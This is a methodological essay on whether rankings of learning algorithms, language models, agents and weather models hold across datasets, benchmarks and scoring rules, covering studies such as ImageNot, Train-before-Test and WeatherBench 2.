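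To compare algorithms across several problems, Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends tests based on ranks. The Wilcoxon test takes the difference between two algorithms on each dataset, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the large ones mostly favor the same algorithm. The Friedman test ranks all the algorithms on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than expected by chance. If they do, a further test, commonly the Nemenyi test, shows which pairs differ. With five algorithms and ten datasets, the Nemenyi test requires two average ranks to be about 1.9 places apart. With 100 datasets, it requires about 0.6. All these tests treat each dataset as one observation, so repeating training runs on a single dataset does not add observations.

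A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. Williams therefore recommends deciding in advance which differences count as practically zero, such as anything under one percentage point, and then estimating the probability that the true difference is larger.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that no learning algorithm is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Suppose an algorithm must predict whether each of three new patients will return to hospital. There are eight possible combinations of outcomes, and any three predictions get 1.5 right on average over the eight. The training data don't help, because all eight combinations are compatible with them. If every combination counts equally, a careful algorithm and a coin toss therefore have the same average error on new cases. But in real data some combinations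 are much more likely than others. Two photographs that differ by one pixel almost always show the same object, so an algorithm that relies on this will do better than one that doesn't. Under the theorem, one algorithm could still be the best on every image dataset anyone will ever collect, but proving this would require assumptions about the data.

### ImageNot

We therefore need experiments to find out how far an algorithm's success extends. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024, revised December 2025) asked whether the algorithms that won on ImageNet would also have won on a very different dataset. They built one with the same number of categories and about as many images, but chose everything else to be unlike ImageNet. They built it from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion web images with captions.

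1. They listed the nouns in the captions, using the dictionary WordNet to separate different meanings, and removed every meaning that belonged to an ImageNet category.
2. They dropped meanings with too few images, general terms that had more specific ones on the list, and terms likely to bring up obscene images.
3. They excluded captions that named more than one category. A language model called RoBERTa then compared the remaining captions with the dictionary definitions, and they kept only the nouns whose captions matched well.
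4. From the remaining nouns, they took the 1,000 whose images fitted best according to CLIP, the model that matches images with text.

The resulting categories, such as "cleats" and "batter", are mostly unrelated, whereas ImageNet has more than a hundred kinds of dog. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. The two datasets look so different that a network could classify images by dataset with 97% accuracy.

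Salaudeen and Hardt chose nine architectures, or network designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. Because they knew which ranking they might hope to find, they set rules in advance to keep themselves from tuning until it appeared. They gave every architecture the same number of tuning runs. They started with the settings that developers had used on ImageNet and widened the search for all nine only if a network failed to train.

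Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the nine networks ranked in the same order on both datasets, from most to least accurate: EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer, ResNet, Inception, DenseNet, MobileNet, VGG and AlexNet. The best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the relative accuracies of all nine networks had a correlation of 0.99 between the datasets. A decade of progress on ImageNet therefore carried over to ImageNot, although the drop in accuracy alone would suggest otherwise.

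Nine architectures can appear in 362,880 different orders, so the match is no coincidence. But it is less surprising given which architectures they were. The newest came ten years after the oldest, and hardly anyone would have expected AlexNet to beat ConvNeXt. Close pairs, such as ResNet and DenseNet, are a harder test, but the nine architectures include only a few. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same architectures on CIFAR-10 three times each, the order held on average, but most of the best networks scored too close together to tell apart.

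The architectures were also already successful. Salaudeen and Hardt chose them partly because the main public collections of models include them, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become so popular. The experiment therefore shows that these architectures would also have succeeded on ImageNot, but it can't show whether the designs that failed on ImageNet would have failed there too, or whether researchers working on ImageNot would have invented the same designs.

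The networks had equal tuning budgets but were still trained differently. The starting settings were 90 passes through the data for AlexNet, VGG and ResNet and 600 for ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, although training could stop early. The newest networks were also trained with modern techniques such as blending pairs of training images. The result therefore applies to whole learning algorithms, including their training recipes, and the network designs alone may account for less of the difference.

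### Weaker transfer on other image data

Other retraining studies have found a much weaker relationship with ImageNet results. Some trained networks from scratch, while others took networks already trained on ImageNet and continued training them on the new data, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is closer to what engineers do, but its results combine the effect of the algorithm with the effect of what the network learned from ImageNet.

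| Study | Architectures | Training on the new data | New data | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaudeen and Hardt | 9 famous ones | From scratch | ImageNot | 0.99, identical order |
| Kornblith and colleagues | 16 modern ones | From scratch | 5 larger datasets | 0.86 |
| Kornblith and colleagues | 16 modern ones | From scratch | 7 datasets with under 10,000 training images | 0.29 |
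| Tuggener and colleagues | 500 random ones | From scratch | 8 datasets | 0.19 on average, from −0.44 to 0.97 |
| Fang and colleagues | Those of 19 with over 70% on ImageNet | Fine-tuning | 6 real-world datasets | 0.05 to 0.44 |

The seven small datasets in Kornblith and colleagues' study, which include flowers, pets, cars and aircraft, have between 2,040 and 8,144 training images each. A correlation of 0.29 among 16 networks could easily be due to chance. When the team fine-tuned the networks instead, the correlation across all 12 datasets was 0.96.

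Tuggener and colleagues generated 500 architectures at random, all needing about the same amount of computation. The architectures' ranking on ImageNet was almost the same as their ranking on photographs of beetles. It was unrelated to their ranking on photographs of cracked concrete, where nearly every network was close to perfect. On images of power lines the ranking was partly reversed, so choosing an architecture for that dataset by its ImageNet accuracy would have been worse than choosing at random.

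Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, used images collected for practical purposes, such as diagnosing eye disease, finding skin cancer or identifying animals in camera traps. They tuned each network extensively. Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy seemed to do better, but much of this trend came from AlexNet and other weak networks. Above 70% ImageNet accuracy, the trend mostly disappeared. On four of the six datasets, ten more points of ImageNet accuracy brought a gain of half a point or less.

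On satellite images, most networks were already above 99%, so there was little left to gain. On eye scans, the score measured agreement with doctors' grades, where 1 is perfect, and the winners of a public contest had reached 0.936. When Fang and colleagues entered three of their networks, two scored 0.896 and one 0.890, even after they had added training data and more varied distortions of the images. These additions had raised the scores by at least 0.03, while a better ImageNet architecture brought no clear gain.

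### What could reconcile the results

The spread of the architectures' ImageNet accuracies explains part of the disagreement. Suppose ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on a new dataset, among networks whose ImageNet accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. Among similar networks with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the correlation on the same datasets would fall to about 0.69. The nine ImageNot architectures span 28 points, and the networks in the studies with weak correlations mostly span far less. But a narrower range doesn't flatten the underlying slope, so the nearly flat slopes that Fang and colleagues found must have another cause.

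They suggest the source of the images as the explanation. ImageNet, ImageNot and the 12 datasets in Kornblith's study all come from the web, while their own six datasets do not. This explanation fits most of the results, but not those for the beetle dataset, which consists of images of museum specimens and gave Tuggener and colleagues their highest correlation, 0.97.

Tuggener and colleagues point to the number of categories instead. They made smaller versions of ImageNet from randomly chosen categories. With 100 categories, the order of the architectures stayed nearly the same, but with two it was practically unrelated to the original order. When they compared each new dataset with the ImageNet version that had the most similar number of categories, the average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.51. The results for the beetle dataset, with 291 categories, and ImageNot, with 1,000, are consistent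 with this explanation. But Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories.

On CIFAR-10, Tuggener and colleagues had found a slightly negative correlation. The most likely reason is the choice of architectures. Random designs that need equal computation differ mainly in shape, and the best shape depends on the data. The best networks for ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best for power lines had fewer. Famous architectures also differ in size and training recipe, and the later ones have advantages in both that help on many kinds of images. The size of the dataset probably matters too when training starts from scratch, as with Kornblith's small datasets. But it can't explain the results on eye scans or diseased leaves, because those datasets were about as large as ones on which fine-tuned networks had kept their ImageNet order.

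No single explanation covers all the studies, but together they suggest that someone with a million varied web photographs can choose a recent architecture by its ImageNet rank. A researcher with only 3,000 eye scans should try several architectures, including older ones and ones that need less compute, and put the remaining effort into collecting more data and improving training.

### How many datasets a claim needs

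ImageNot is one dataset, and Fang and colleagues used six. A claim that one algorithm is usually better than another needs at least six datasets to pass the Wilcoxon test at the usual 5% level, even if that algorithm wins on all of them. If the two are equally good, one or the other will win on all of five datasets about 6% of the time, and on all of six about 3% of the time.

Ranking many algorithms takes far more. The best evidence comes from prediction with tables, such as spreadsheets of wages or clinical trials, because researchers can train on a table quickly. *STRABLE* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 tables that contain both text and numbers. Its team tested 445 combinations of a method for turning text into numbers and a learning algorithm. To find out whether other tables would have given the same ranking, they repeatedly drew two separate groups of tables from the 108 and compared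 the rankings with Kendall's correlation:

$$\tau = 1-2\times\text{(share of pairs in opposite order)}$$

Rankings from two groups of 54 tables had an average correlation of 0.86, so they ordered 7% of method pairs differently. The team estimates that rankings from two benchmarks of 108 tables would have a correlation of 0.90. The ranking from one such benchmark should have a higher correlation, about 0.93, with the ranking over all tables of the same kind, because the latter has no sampling noise. At 0.93, 3.5% of pairs are still in the wrong order, or about 170 pairs among 100 methods. Most of these pairs are probably close competitors, which are often the ones people want to compare.

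These estimates treat the 108 tables as a random sample from a larger population, and the ranking depends heavily on what that population contains. *STRABLE* compared the third of tables with the most words per cell with the third with the fewest. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.09, so nearly half of all pairs changed order. Large language models were among the best tools for reading long passages, but simple methods were enough for short entries such as names and codes. Someone whose tables contain product reviews may learn more from five similar tables than from all 108.

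A few well-chosen datasets can sometimes stand in for many. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, studied 112 datasets of time series, such as heart recordings. They described each dataset by features such as its size and typical patterns, and compared several ways of choosing a small subset. One method starts with the most unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. With their best method, the ranking on five datasets had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on all 112. For recommender systems, with 30 datasets, careful selection was hardly better than random selection.

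Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are on different scales. For typical data, a Spearman correlation of 0.95 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.81, which means that the two rankings order nearly 10% of pairs differently. Gusev and Zaytsev measured agreement with the full set of 112 datasets, so their result shows that five datasets can replace the full set, but not that the full set represents all time series.

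Researchers who choose datasets after seeing results can make almost any method look good. Suppose a new algorithm is exactly as good as its rival, and each has an even chance of winning on any dataset. A researcher who tries ten datasets will find at least three wins about 95% of the time, and could publish only those. Liao and colleagues found that most machine learning papers test on three datasets or fewer, so readers would notice nothing unusual. A researcher may also select datasets this way without meaning to mislead, by honestly deciding that the ones where the method failed were unsuitable. Gusev and Zaytsev's methods for selecting datasets avoid this problem because they use only features of the datasets, which researchers can compute before training any model.

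## Whether rankings of language models agree across benchmarks

The retraining experiments on images gave every learning algorithm the same training data. Outsiders can't do this with large language models, because a single training run costs too much and developers often keep their training text secret. Researchers instead rank finished models on many benchmarks and check whether the rankings agree. If they do, a model's rank on one benchmark helps predict its rank on others, as extrapolation requires. If benchmarks meant to measure the same ability disagree, it is also unclear what a high score on any of them means, which is a problem for conceptualization.

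*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ordered about 24% of model pairs differently on average. Benchmarks on similar subjects did not always agree better. GSM8K and MathQA both consist of mathematical word problems, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.55, lower than their average correlation of 0.64 with tests of common sense.

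### Unequal preparation

Rankings may disagree across benchmarks because some models have had more practice for certain tests. Suppose model A would score 80% on either of two benchmarks with practice, model B would score 75%, and either model would score ten points lower without practice. B's training data happens to include thousands of exam questions in the style of the first benchmark, while A's does not. B then wins the first benchmark by 75% to 70%. Neither model has practiced for the second, so A wins it by 70% to 65%. The rankings disagree even though A is better by five points whenever the two have had equal practice.

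Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean adding material relevant to a benchmark's task to the training data. It differs from leakage, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data. Developers who train on the test task are not cheating, and keeping the test questions secret doesn't remove the advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that this training may explain why some families of models seem better than others. Their department, Social Foundations of Computation, reports that once old and new models have all trained on the same relevant material, they follow the same scaling law on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, so the newer models' apparent advantage at a given scale disappears.

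### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by fine-tuning all 61 models separately for each of the 24 benchmarks. They trained each model for five passes over up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training questions. They tried three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then scored the resulting 1,464 fine-tuned models on the usual test questions.

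| Rankings compared | Kendall correlation without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open, a question-answering test, and the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Language understanding and question answering | 0.37 | 0.76 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs, and the share of model pairs in opposite order fell from about 24% to 12%.

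To check whether the fine-tuning itself had made the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues ranked the original models by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. Among base models, which have had no training in following instructions, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned order therefore seems to reflect something the models already had. The evidence is weaker for instruction-tuned models, where the correlation was 0.51.

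The figure of 0.76 is probably still too high for someone choosing among similar models. The models in the study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and a large spread raises correlations, as it did among image classifiers. This spread can't explain the rise from 0.52, since the same models were used both times. But Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. The rise may be smaller on such benchmarks.

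The right ranking depends on how someone will use the model. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents needs to know how good the model can become. A company that will use the model unchanged benefits from any task-specific training the developer gave it, as long as those tasks resemble the company's work. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning in addition to ordinary testing.

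Tuning every model equally before the test is also often impractical, because many newer benchmarks have no training questions and some commercial providers don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the first problem with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training set. This method also brings the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA closer together. If organizers required equal tuning, developers would have less reason to tailor models to a leaderboard. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing strategy alone. With equal tuning before the test, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models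 by their underlying quality.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists use two checks to find out what a test measures. Convergent validity means the test agrees with other tests of the same thing. GSM8K and MathQA, for example, should rank models similarly if both measure skill at word problems. Discriminant validity means the test agrees less with tests of other things. A test of social bias should not rank models in nearly the same order as a test of reasoning, because a model could reason well and still give biased answers.

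*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the September 2026 study of 53 models, applies both checks to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, grouped by similar aims. The team ran each model on up to 1,000 questions per benchmark. They dropped four benchmarks on which the top models barely outperformed the median model, and four whose results depended on answer format. They then calculated Spearman correlations between every pair of rankings from the remaining 48.

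| Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests of refusal, safety detection and bias | Correlations within each group were often near or below zero |
| Tests of reasoning and knowledge | Rankings agreed about as well between the groups as within them |
| BBQ-accuracy, a test of bias | Closer to reasoning tests than to other bias tests, by 0.15 |
| DecodingTrust-Fair, a test of bias | Closer to knowledge tests than to other bias tests, by 0.14 |
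| OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals | Closer to its own group than to tests of capabilities, by 0.52 to 0.62 |

The differences in the last three rows compare average correlations, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.

The questions in BBQ suggest why it behaves like a reasoning test. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. A better score may therefore just mean that the model reasons better, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

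In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model uses details such as sex, race and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its score is worse when its predictions differ more between groups. A model that has learned more about real inequality may predict larger differences and score worse, which would explain why DecodingTrust-Fair scores correlated negatively with scores on tests of knowledge.

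Low agreement between tests of bias doesn't prove that any of them is faulty, because bias may consist of several separate tendencies. Similarly, doctors score newborns on five signs, including pulse and breathing, and the total is useful even though the signs need not rise and fall together. The study could not settle whether bias consists of separate tendencies because the benchmarks' designers rarely said precisely what they meant by it.

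High agreement can also be misleading. Tests of reasoning and knowledge may rank models similarly because some models are better at nearly everything, and the study did not remove this general factor. Zhang and colleagues found that a single factor explained 70% of the variation in their scores before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards, and that this factor rose with the amount of computation used in training. Fine-tuning therefore made tests of the same ability agree more closely, but did little to distinguish them from tests of other abilities. After fine-tuning, tests of common sense agreed slightly better with tests of question answering (0.81) than with one another (0.76). A model's lead on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore better evidence that the model is stronger in general than that it is especially good at reasoning.

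### Formats and scoring rules

Two benchmarks may also agree because they share a format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, one benchmark's rankings by bias against women and by racial bias agreed more closely than two different benchmarks' rankings by gender bias. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. This second result is less convincing than it looks, because nearly all the tests that used a language model as judge were tests of refusal, which makes the effects of format and concept hard to separate. The main exception to this overlap was a multiple-choice test of refusal, whose ranking resembled those of other multiple-choice tests.

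Scoring rules can change a ranking even when the task is the same. The instructions for bAbI, one of the benchmarks the team dropped, required a single-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a route in two steps, such as "west north". One-word answers to these questions got no credit, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar problem in cybersecurity. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify attackers, but their rankings of the same ten models had correlations of only 0.29 for rating severity and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The two benchmarks used different methods to extract answers from the models' text and different rules for attackers with several names. With only ten models, correlations this low are hard to distinguish from zero.

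Engineers often have a narrower purpose than a benchmark's name suggests. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches about 70,000 benchmark questions for those relevant to a stated purpose. A language model judged 87% of the results relevant when the search was for tests of writing functions in Python, compared with 10% for Go. A high score for "programming" may therefore be weak evidence of a model's ability in Go.

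They also tested whether relevant questions retrieved from other sources would preserve a benchmark's ranking of eight models. Rankings from small sets of questions can differ by chance, so they compared the result with how well random parts of the benchmark agreed with the whole. The ranking held up well for some purposes but partly reversed for others. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice quiz about Hinduism came nearly last on questions about Hinduism from HellaSwag, a test of completing passages. One of those passages was about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, and a model could complete it sensibly without knowing the name of any god. People had judged the retrieved questions at least partly relevant on average, so the reversal mainly shows that sharing a topic is weak evidence that questions test the same skill.

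### Rankings of agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with the help of a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. The same model can do well with one scaffold and badly with another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how much the choice of scaffold affects rankings. Their main data came from nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and covered 54 models, 13 scaffolds and almost 30,000 task attempts.

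They define the reliability of a model ranking as

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\,n_S}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ is the variance from different models being suited to different tasks, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ is the variance from different models being suited to different scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining noise. The benchmark has $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds. If the reliability were 1, the models' relative scores would stay the same on new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

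Reliability on the nine benchmarks was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (one model with one scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves. A company can therefore trust these leaderboards when choosing a complete system, but often not when choosing a model to use with its own scaffold.

Adding more tasks would hardly improve reliability, because as $n_T$ grows, the second and fourth terms in the denominator approach zero but $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_S$ remains. If $\sigma_{MS}^2$ is as large as $\sigma_M^2$ and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests the ability to use websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are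 rough.

They project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their adjusted model ranking had an average Kendall correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by simple average score. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

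### Combining several rankings into one

When benchmarks disagree, leaderboards often combine them by averaging each model's rank. Which of two models comes out ahead can then depend on which other models are on the list. Suppose models A and B have taken five tests, and someone adds a weak model, C. If C beats A on some tests but never beats B, A's average rank gets worse while B's stays the same, so B can overtake A even though neither model's scores have changed.

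| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 78 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 71 | 44 |
| 3 | 90 | 85 | 61 |
| 4 | 60 | 66 | 62 |
| 5 | 55 | 60 | 57 |
| Average rank without C | 1.4 | 1.6 | – |
| Average rank with C | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Without C, A ranks first. Adding C puts B first, although A's and B's scores have not changed. C comes last overall, but it beats A on tests 4 and 5, which moves A down to third place on both.

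*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always satisfy three conditions. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the preferred candidate must finish ahead. The order of two candidates must depend only on how voters order those two. No single voter may decide every result. Ordering models by their average rank across the tests breaks the second condition.

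Averaging the scores avoids this problem, since adding C leaves A's average at 72.4 and B's at 72.0. But the result then depends on the scale of each test. If test 5 were scored out of 200 instead of 100, A would get 110 on it and B 120, and B would have the higher average.

Zhang and Hardt measured how strongly such irrelevant changes affect real leaderboards that combine several tests. Their department, Social Foundations of Computation, lists results for seven leaderboards that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more the tests within a leaderboard disagreed about the order of the models, the more its overall ranking changed. Adding other models can reverse the order of A and B by average rank only if the tests disagree about which of the two is better. If A beats B on every test, A has the better average rank no matter how many models are added.

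Hardy and colleagues advise combining varied benchmarks, assuming that the aim is to rank models over a wide range of tasks. A ranking from one benchmark would then be stable but biased towards that benchmark's tasks. Where tests disagree, publishing the separate results lets readers decide how much each test matters to them.

### What benchmark papers report

Developers could find many of these problems before they release a benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often developers look for them. The researchers started with more than 46,000 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

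In 78.2% of the papers, the benchmark's designers defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Designers offered some evidence of validity in 53.4% of papers and compared their benchmark with others for a similar concept in 35.2%. They used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results in only 16.0%, so most papers did not help readers judge whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

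These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, they would give the same answer about 76% of the time at that level of agreement. The survey also counts every paper equally, however many developers use its benchmark.

A survey of papers can show that designers left out a definition or a statistical test, but not that their benchmark is invalid. A benchmark may rank models correctly even if its designers never checked, and one with a careful definition and a plausible argument behind it may still measure something else. The claim on the website of Bean and colleagues that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters" therefore goes further than the survey allows. Researchers could find out that BBQ-accuracy behaves like a reasoning test only by running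 models on it and comparing the results with those of other benchmarks.

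## How the choice of measure changes the ranking of weather models

Weather models can rank differently on the same forecasts when researchers measure error differently. Models that learn from past weather now lead on most measures of average accuracy, but whether they also lead on record-breaking weather has depended on how researchers scored them.

### What WeatherBench 2 tests

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark for global forecasts from one to 14 days ahead. Four of its eight main variables describe conditions at the surface (temperature, wind speed, air pressure and precipitation), and the other four describe the air higher up. In the test year, 2020, each model starts a new forecast every 12 hours. The organizers compare the forecasts with the weather that followed, on a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart, or about 170 km at the equator. They can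 compare models with different resolutions on this coarse grid, but it hides any advantage a model has in predicting fine detail.

Google Research's *WeatherBench 2* benchmark has no overall winner, because it ranks models separately for each variable and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). According to its website, one user may worry about wind gusts and another about average temperatures.

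Nobody measures the weather at every point on the globe, so the benchmark uses a reconstruction called ERA5 as the truth. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5 by combining observations with short forecasts from a 2016 version of its own weather model. ERA5 gives a best estimate of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. It is more accurate for some variables than others, and its precipitation estimates sometimes differ greatly from rain gauge measurements.

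ERA5 also gives learned models an advantage, since most of them train on it and start their test forecasts from it. Its estimate for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, while a forecaster working in real time has only three hours' worth. For GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, the starting time changed the error by up to 5%, partly for this reason. Rasp and colleagues score ECMWF's own forecasts against ECMWF's real-time estimates instead, because those forecasts would have an error from the start if scored against ERA5. The forecasts are therefore not all scored against the same data.

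### Physics-based and learned models

ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, is the physics-based model usually used for comparison. It divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km wide and uses the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics to calculate, step by step, how air, heat and moisture move between them. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. A 15-day run takes about 50 minutes on 64 machines with 128 processor cores each.

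GraphCast learned from four decades of ERA5 data to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, without built-in physical equations. It makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the input for the next. Training took four weeks on 32 chips, but a forecast takes about a minute on one chip. Most learned models still need a physics-based system to estimate the starting conditions. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental model that works directly from observations.

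Physics-based models were far ahead of learned models when the first WeatherBench appeared in 2020, but learned models now lead on many measures. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that Google DeepMind's model had predicted hurricane tracks more accurately so far that year than any other public model or the official US forecasts. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the improvement gives up to an extra day of warning.

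### Why squared error favours smooth forecasts

The main WeatherBench measure for single forecasts is the root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(f_i-o_i)^2}$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast and $o_i$ the true value for one place and time, $N$ is the number of such cases, and the weight $w_i$ adjusts for the area that each grid point represents. Let $Y$ be the weather that will occur, which is uncertain when the forecaster has to choose a value $x$. The expected squared error is

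$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-Y)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\big(x-\mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2$$

so the best choice is the average of the possible outcomes, even if that average is itself impossible. Suppose a cold front will either reach a town by noon, making it 10 °C, or arrive later, leaving it at 20 °C, with equal chances. A forecast of 15 °C is always wrong by five degrees, so its RMSE is 5. A forecast of 10 °C or 20 °C is exactly right half the time and wrong by ten degrees otherwise, for an RMSE of 7.1. Even a perfect simulation of the atmosphere would have this disadvantage if it produced one of the possible outcomes at random. Its expected squared error would be twice the variance, making its RMSE 41% higher than that of the average.

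ECMWF's own forecasts show the effect. Besides HRES, ECMWF runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. Their average is unrealistic because it blurs storms and fronts. But it has a lower RMSE than HRES beyond about two days ahead for pressure and temperature, and 12 hours ahead for wind and humidity.

The effect is worst for storm forecasts. Suppose a storm adds 20 m/s to the wind at the third and fourth of ten places in a row. One forecaster predicts a storm of the right strength but puts it at the fifth and sixth. Another predicts no storm, and a third spreads a weaker wind over all four places.

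| Forecast | Places with an error | Error at each | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right strength, wrong place | 4 | 20 m/s | 12.6 m/s |
| No storm | 2 | 20 m/s | 8.9 m/s |
| 10 m/s extra over all four places | 4 | 10 m/s | 6.3 m/s |

A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it didn't. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Extreme Weather Bench* that it also applies to timing, so a forecast that predicts a storm a few hours too late can score worse than one that predicts no storm.

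Many learned models are trained to minimize squared error, so their forecasts blur whatever they can't predict. HRES doesn't minimize any measure of error. Learned models may therefore do better on RMSE partly because their forecasts are blurred, and not only because they contain more information about the weather.

### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who can give probabilities has no reason to blur. For the cold front, the honest forecast is a 50% chance of 10 °C and a 50% chance of 20 °C. The usual measure for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the value that occurs, then

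$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The first term on the right is the average distance between forecast and outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. The honest forecast of the front scores $5-2.5=2.5$ whichever way the weather turns out. For a single value, the CRPS is just the size of the error, so forecasts of 10, 15 and 20 °C all average 5. In general, forecasters get the best expected CRPS by stating the true probabilities. Measures with this property are called proper.

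HRES and GraphCast each give only one value per place and time. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) proposes converting every model's output into probabilities by the same method and comparing the results by CRPS. For each place and lead time, the method finds the probabilities that would have scored best over the test year. The only constraint is that a higher output can't lead to a lower forecast. A model that is always two degrees too cold, or that shrinks every departure from normal by a third, therefore scores the same as it would without the fault. Gneiting and colleagues call the resulting score the "potential CRPS".

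They demonstrated the idea on 10,000 simulated cases, computing two forecasts from the same information. One forecast was the mean, and the other was the value that the outcome would stay below 90% of the time. The mean had a much lower RMSE (7.6 against 12.5), but the second forecast scored better on a measure designed for the 90% level (1.43 against 2.58). Both had a potential CRPS of 3.52, as they should, because neither contained more information than the other.

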